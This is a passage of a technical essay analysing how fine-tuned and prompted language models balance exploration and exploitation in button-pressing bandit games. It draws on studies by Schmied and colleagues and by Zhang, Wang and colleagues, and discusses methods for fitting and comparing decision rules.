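Schmied and colleagues then fine-tuned the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning. The models wrote their own reasoning and chose a button. Their reward was the payoff, with a penalty of 5 for answers that named no valid button. Training ran for 30,000 updates on a pool of 512 games.

They report performance as regret, the average payoff of the best button minus that of the button pressed, added up over the game. With ten buttons, random pressing would cost about 20 points in 50 presses. The published curves show lower regret after training for both models, though still generally above that of UCB. These are the other results for the 2B model with ten buttons:

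| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons tried | 40% | about 52% |
| Frequent button chosen, after up to 10 repetitions | 70% | 35% |
| Greedy button chosen | 22% | 30% |
| Any other button chosen | 8% | 35% |

After many repetitions, the trained model still often copied the frequent button. Coverage fell at first and was lower after 10,000 updates than before training, so stopping the study there would have shown the opposite effect on exploration.

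Coverage rose so little partly because trying a fifth button adds little reward. The best of four buttons has an average payoff of 0.80, and the best of five has 0.83. A fifth button is therefore worth less than 2 points over a whole game, while luck alone makes the total vary by about 7. When the researchers added a 1-point bonus for each button the model tried for the first time in a game, coverage reached 70%, compared with 50% after ordinary training.

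Lower regret doesn't show which rule a model has learned. In another experiment, Schmied and colleagues made the models press every button once at the start and then choose freely. This reduced regret more than any other method they tried, and the 27B model came close to UCB. Supervised fine-tuning on UCB's choices also brought the 2B model's regret to about UCB's level, with or without written reasoning. A model that had learned only to try every button once and then choose the one with the highest average reward so far might have had nearly as little regret.

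### Is less copying a new rule?

The fall in copying from 70% to 35% looks like the best evidence in this study for a structural change, because the model seems to have replaced a rule that ignores payoffs with a different one. But lower choice sensitivity can also shift choices this way, since most of the lost choices went to "other" buttons rather than the greedy one.

We can estimate how much of the change lower sensitivity could explain by treating the shares in the table as probabilities and dividing the "other" choices evenly among eight buttons. A change in sensitivity alone multiplies all log-odds by the same factor. A factor of 0.53 raises the "other" choices from 8% to the observed 35%. It also predicts 42% for the frequent button and 23% for the greedy one, compared with the observed 35% and 30%. Lower sensitivity could therefore account for about four fifths of the fall in copying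 but almost none of the rise in greedy choices. This estimate is rough because averages over many histories need not follow a formula for single choices.

It is also unclear whether the 2B model was copying the most frequent button. In these histories, that button was always the most recent one too, so a model that repeats its last press would make the same choice. The button also had the least uncertain payoff, so a model that avoids uncertainty, with a negative φ, would choose it as well. In that case, training might have changed only the size of φ. Histories in which the most frequent button is not the most recent, and another button's payoff is just as certain, would distinguish these explanations.

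### Is wider coverage a bonus or noise?

Either kind of exploration could explain the increase in coverage. In a game with ten buttons, a model that stays with one button but presses a random one 8% of the time covers about 40% of them. If it presses at random 13% of the time, it covers about 53%. A small increase in random presses would therefore be enough to explain the whole change after training.

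The two kinds of exploration produce different patterns of button presses, however. With random presses, the model keeps finding new buttons throughout the game and also returns to buttons that have already proved bad, whereas a large enough bonus makes it try every button early on. Schmied and colleagues could check for both differences in their existing data by recording when each button was first pressed and dividing "other" choices into untried buttons and poor ones.

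The model's sampling settings make it harder to describe its exploration as random. Schmied and colleagues evaluated their models at temperature 0 by default, where the same history should always produce the same answer. If training had only made the final token probabilities more even, the most probable answer would not have changed, and coverage would have stayed the same. A low fitted θ would therefore mean that payoffs and uncertainty explain little of the model's behaviour, not that it chose by chance.

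Similarly, a model trained with the exploration bonus in its reward may have learned to favor buttons whose rewards are more uncertain, or only to press buttons it hasn't tried. Once it has tried every button, only the first rule will still lead it back to those it has pressed least.

To answer these questions, a researcher needs to fit the directed-exploration formula, with an added term for repeating the last press, to the model's choices before and after training. The researcher should compare this fit with those of two other rules, one that only copies and one that mixes copying with exploration. Schmied and colleagues did not fit any decision model, but another group has fitted most of this formula to other language models.

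### Fitting exploration in people and language models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used this formula:

P(k) = e^(θ(Qₖ + φSₖ + ρLₖ)) / Σⱼ e^(θ(Qⱼ + φSⱼ + ρLⱼ))

L is 1 for the option chosen in the previous round and 0 for the others, so a positive ρ is a tendency to repeat a choice. The estimates Q and S come from a learning rule called the Kalman filter. After a payoff r from the chosen option, it updates them as follows:

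g = S² / (S² + σ²)

Q ← Q + g(r − Q)

S² ← (1 − g)S²

σ² is the variance of single payoffs, and g determines how far the estimate moves toward the new payoff. When the chooser knows little about an option, S is large, so one payoff changes the option's estimate a lot.

In the stable task, 45 people and several commercial language models played ten-round games with two slot machines whose average payoffs stayed fixed within a game. To vary thinking, the researchers asked ordinary chat models either to answer directly or to think out loud, and changed the thinking settings of o3-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash. They did not fine-tune any model.

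The table gives the paper's average estimates for each group. I added the last column, which gives the predicted probability of trying the other machine after a first play on one machine earns 5 points. At that stage, Q is 4.5 and S is 3.0 for the machine already played, and Q is 0 and S is 10 for the other.

| | θ | φ | ρ | Tries the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.436 | 1.075 | 1.076 | 69% |
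| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.206 | −0.264 | 0.591 | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking out loud | 0.291 | 0.108 | −0.099 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 0.265 | −0.220 | 0.520 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 0.319 | 2.552 | 2.021 | 97% |
| o3-mini, low thinking | 0.384 | 1.198 | 3.905 | 49% |
| o3-mini, high thinking | 0.416 | 2.562 | 4.638 | 97% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, thinking off | 0.151 | 0.361 | 2.409 | 34% |
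| Gemini-2.5-flash, thinking on | 0.449 | 1.098 | 0.235 | 79% |

In all four models, thinking raised both the choice sensitivity and the bonus, so the models explored less at random and more where they had something to learn. Counting only how often each model switched machines would not have separated these effects.

More directed exploration did not always lower regret. DeepSeek-V3's regret rose from 10.9 to 16.6 points when it wrote out its reasoning, and o3-mini's rose from 11.9 to 14.1 at its high thinking setting. A ten-round game leaves little time to benefit from what exploration reveals.

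Zhang and colleagues also compared this formula with simpler versions and with a probit model, a regression in which the effect of a difference in payoffs can depend on how uncertain both machines are. They scored each on choices left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash, the same type of model fitted best at both levels of thinking, so the difference between levels looks like a change in parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, the softmax formula fitted better with direct answers (−0.319 per choice, against −0.332 for the probit model), while the probit model fitted better with thinking (−0.314 against −0.324). Gemini-2.0-flash showed a similar switch.

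The estimates for DeepSeek-V3 suggest that as it became more certain about the machines, a given difference in payoffs influenced it less when it answered directly but more when it thought out loud. The margins between the two models are small, and the researchers published no standard errors for them. They also included no heuristic such as copying among their candidates. Still, a change this large with the weights fixed is another reason for a fine-tuning study to give both versions the same opportunity to reason.

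### Stable and changing tasks

In the second task, the average payoffs of four machines drifted over 300 rounds, so a machine that was poor early on could later become the best. Directed exploration here means occasionally returning to neglected machines. Zhang and colleagues compared the language models with 31 people. Each cell below gives the result with no or low thinking first, then with more thinking.

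| | φ | θ × φ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.98 / −10.46 | −0.75 / −0.46 | 3,599 / 2,473 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −4.42 / −3.46 | −0.61 / −0.32 | 3,089 / 1,678 |
| o3-mini | −6.56 / −4.19 | −0.48 / −0.43 | 3,064 / 1,804 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −4.19 / −2.93 | −0.42 / −0.32 | 2,551 / 1,551 |
| People | 0.88 | 0.15 | 1,509 |

The estimated bonus was positive for people and negative for every language model. With thinking enabled, Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-V3 had nearly the same regret as people, but their estimated exploration strategies still differed from people's.

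The product θ × φ is the effect of one point of uncertainty on the log-odds. GPT-4o-mini's φ became more negative with thinking, but θ fell by half, so uncertainty influenced its choices less.

A negative φ in this task also doesn't prove that a model avoids uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues fitted the same formula to choices by UCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, and obtained a φ of −9.98. This is probably because the formula and UCB measure uncertainty differently. In the formula, uncertainty about a machine grows again while it goes unplayed, from about 2 points to about 9, because its payoffs may have drifted. UCB's bonus depends mainly on how many times it has played the machine in total. UCB therefore neglects machines whose uncertainty is high under the formula, which makes the fitted φ negative.

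Their tests with another algorithm, epsilon-greedy, show the same thing in the stable task. It chooses at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise picks the machine with the best average. It has no bonus, yet its fitted φ was −4.5 with 10% random choices and 27 with 90%. If fine-tuning turned a language model from one of these algorithms into the other, the fitted φ would change, but φ would describe neither rule.

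A researcher should therefore simulate model recovery with the rules she suspects before trusting such estimates. Zhang and colleagues recovered φ accurately from simulated choices (0.872 for a true value of 0.879), but they generated those choices from the same formula with parameters typical of people. Their test doesn't show that the method works for a language model with a φ of −8 or a different rule.

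### Comparing rules when choices depend on earlier choices

Cross-validation for separate gambles keeps all repetitions of a problem in the same fold. For a bandit task, it should keep each whole game in the same fold, because every choice and payoff becomes part of the history for the next choice. If a researcher fits a rule to rounds 1 to 20 and 22 to 50 and tests it on round 21, the neighbouring rounds already contain much of the answer. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by leaving out one person, or one complete run of a language model, at a time.

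Even leaving out one run may be too lenient a test in their changing task, where all players faced one of only three prepared payoff sequences. Other runs on the same sequence remained in the fitting data. Leaving out a whole sequence would test whether the fitted rule works on payoffs that were not used to fit it.

Fine-tuning adds a further difficulty because the two versions of the model create different histories. If the untrained model tries four buttons and the trained one tries seven, their data cover different situations, so different rules could fit best even if both versions would act alike in the same situation. The researcher can give both versions identical histories and have each choose the next button, as Schmied and colleagues did in their copying test. These should include histories from both versions' own games as well as random ones, because random histories may not resemble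 any that either version would produce.

She also has to simulate complete games using only the fitted rules. Suppose a model switches buttons in five of the 49 presses after its first. The rule "repeat the last press" predicts the other 44 correctly, or 90%, but in a simulated game it would never leave the first button. Next-choice accuracy doesn't reveal this failure because each prediction is based on the model's actual previous presses, rather than the rule's own.

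The simulated games should reproduce the number of buttons tried, the timing of first presses and the regret. In the changing task, they should also reproduce how often a model chooses the machine with the best record so far. For the language models, that rate typically peaked around round 50 and then fluctuated, while it stayed fairly steady for people. Constant values of θ and φ may not produce such a peak.

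A formula in which random exploration fades with experience might do better. Zhang and colleagues fitted one that adds to each machine's average a random number divided by (N + 1)^α, so the noise shrinks faster when α is larger. In the stable task, α was close to 0 for GPT-4o-mini, and thinking raised it from 0.288 to 0.391 for Gemini-2.5-flash. If a fine-tuned model explores widely at first and less later, this formula should be among the candidates. Without it, a researcher who fits the early and late rounds separately could mistake a single rule with fading noise for two different rules.
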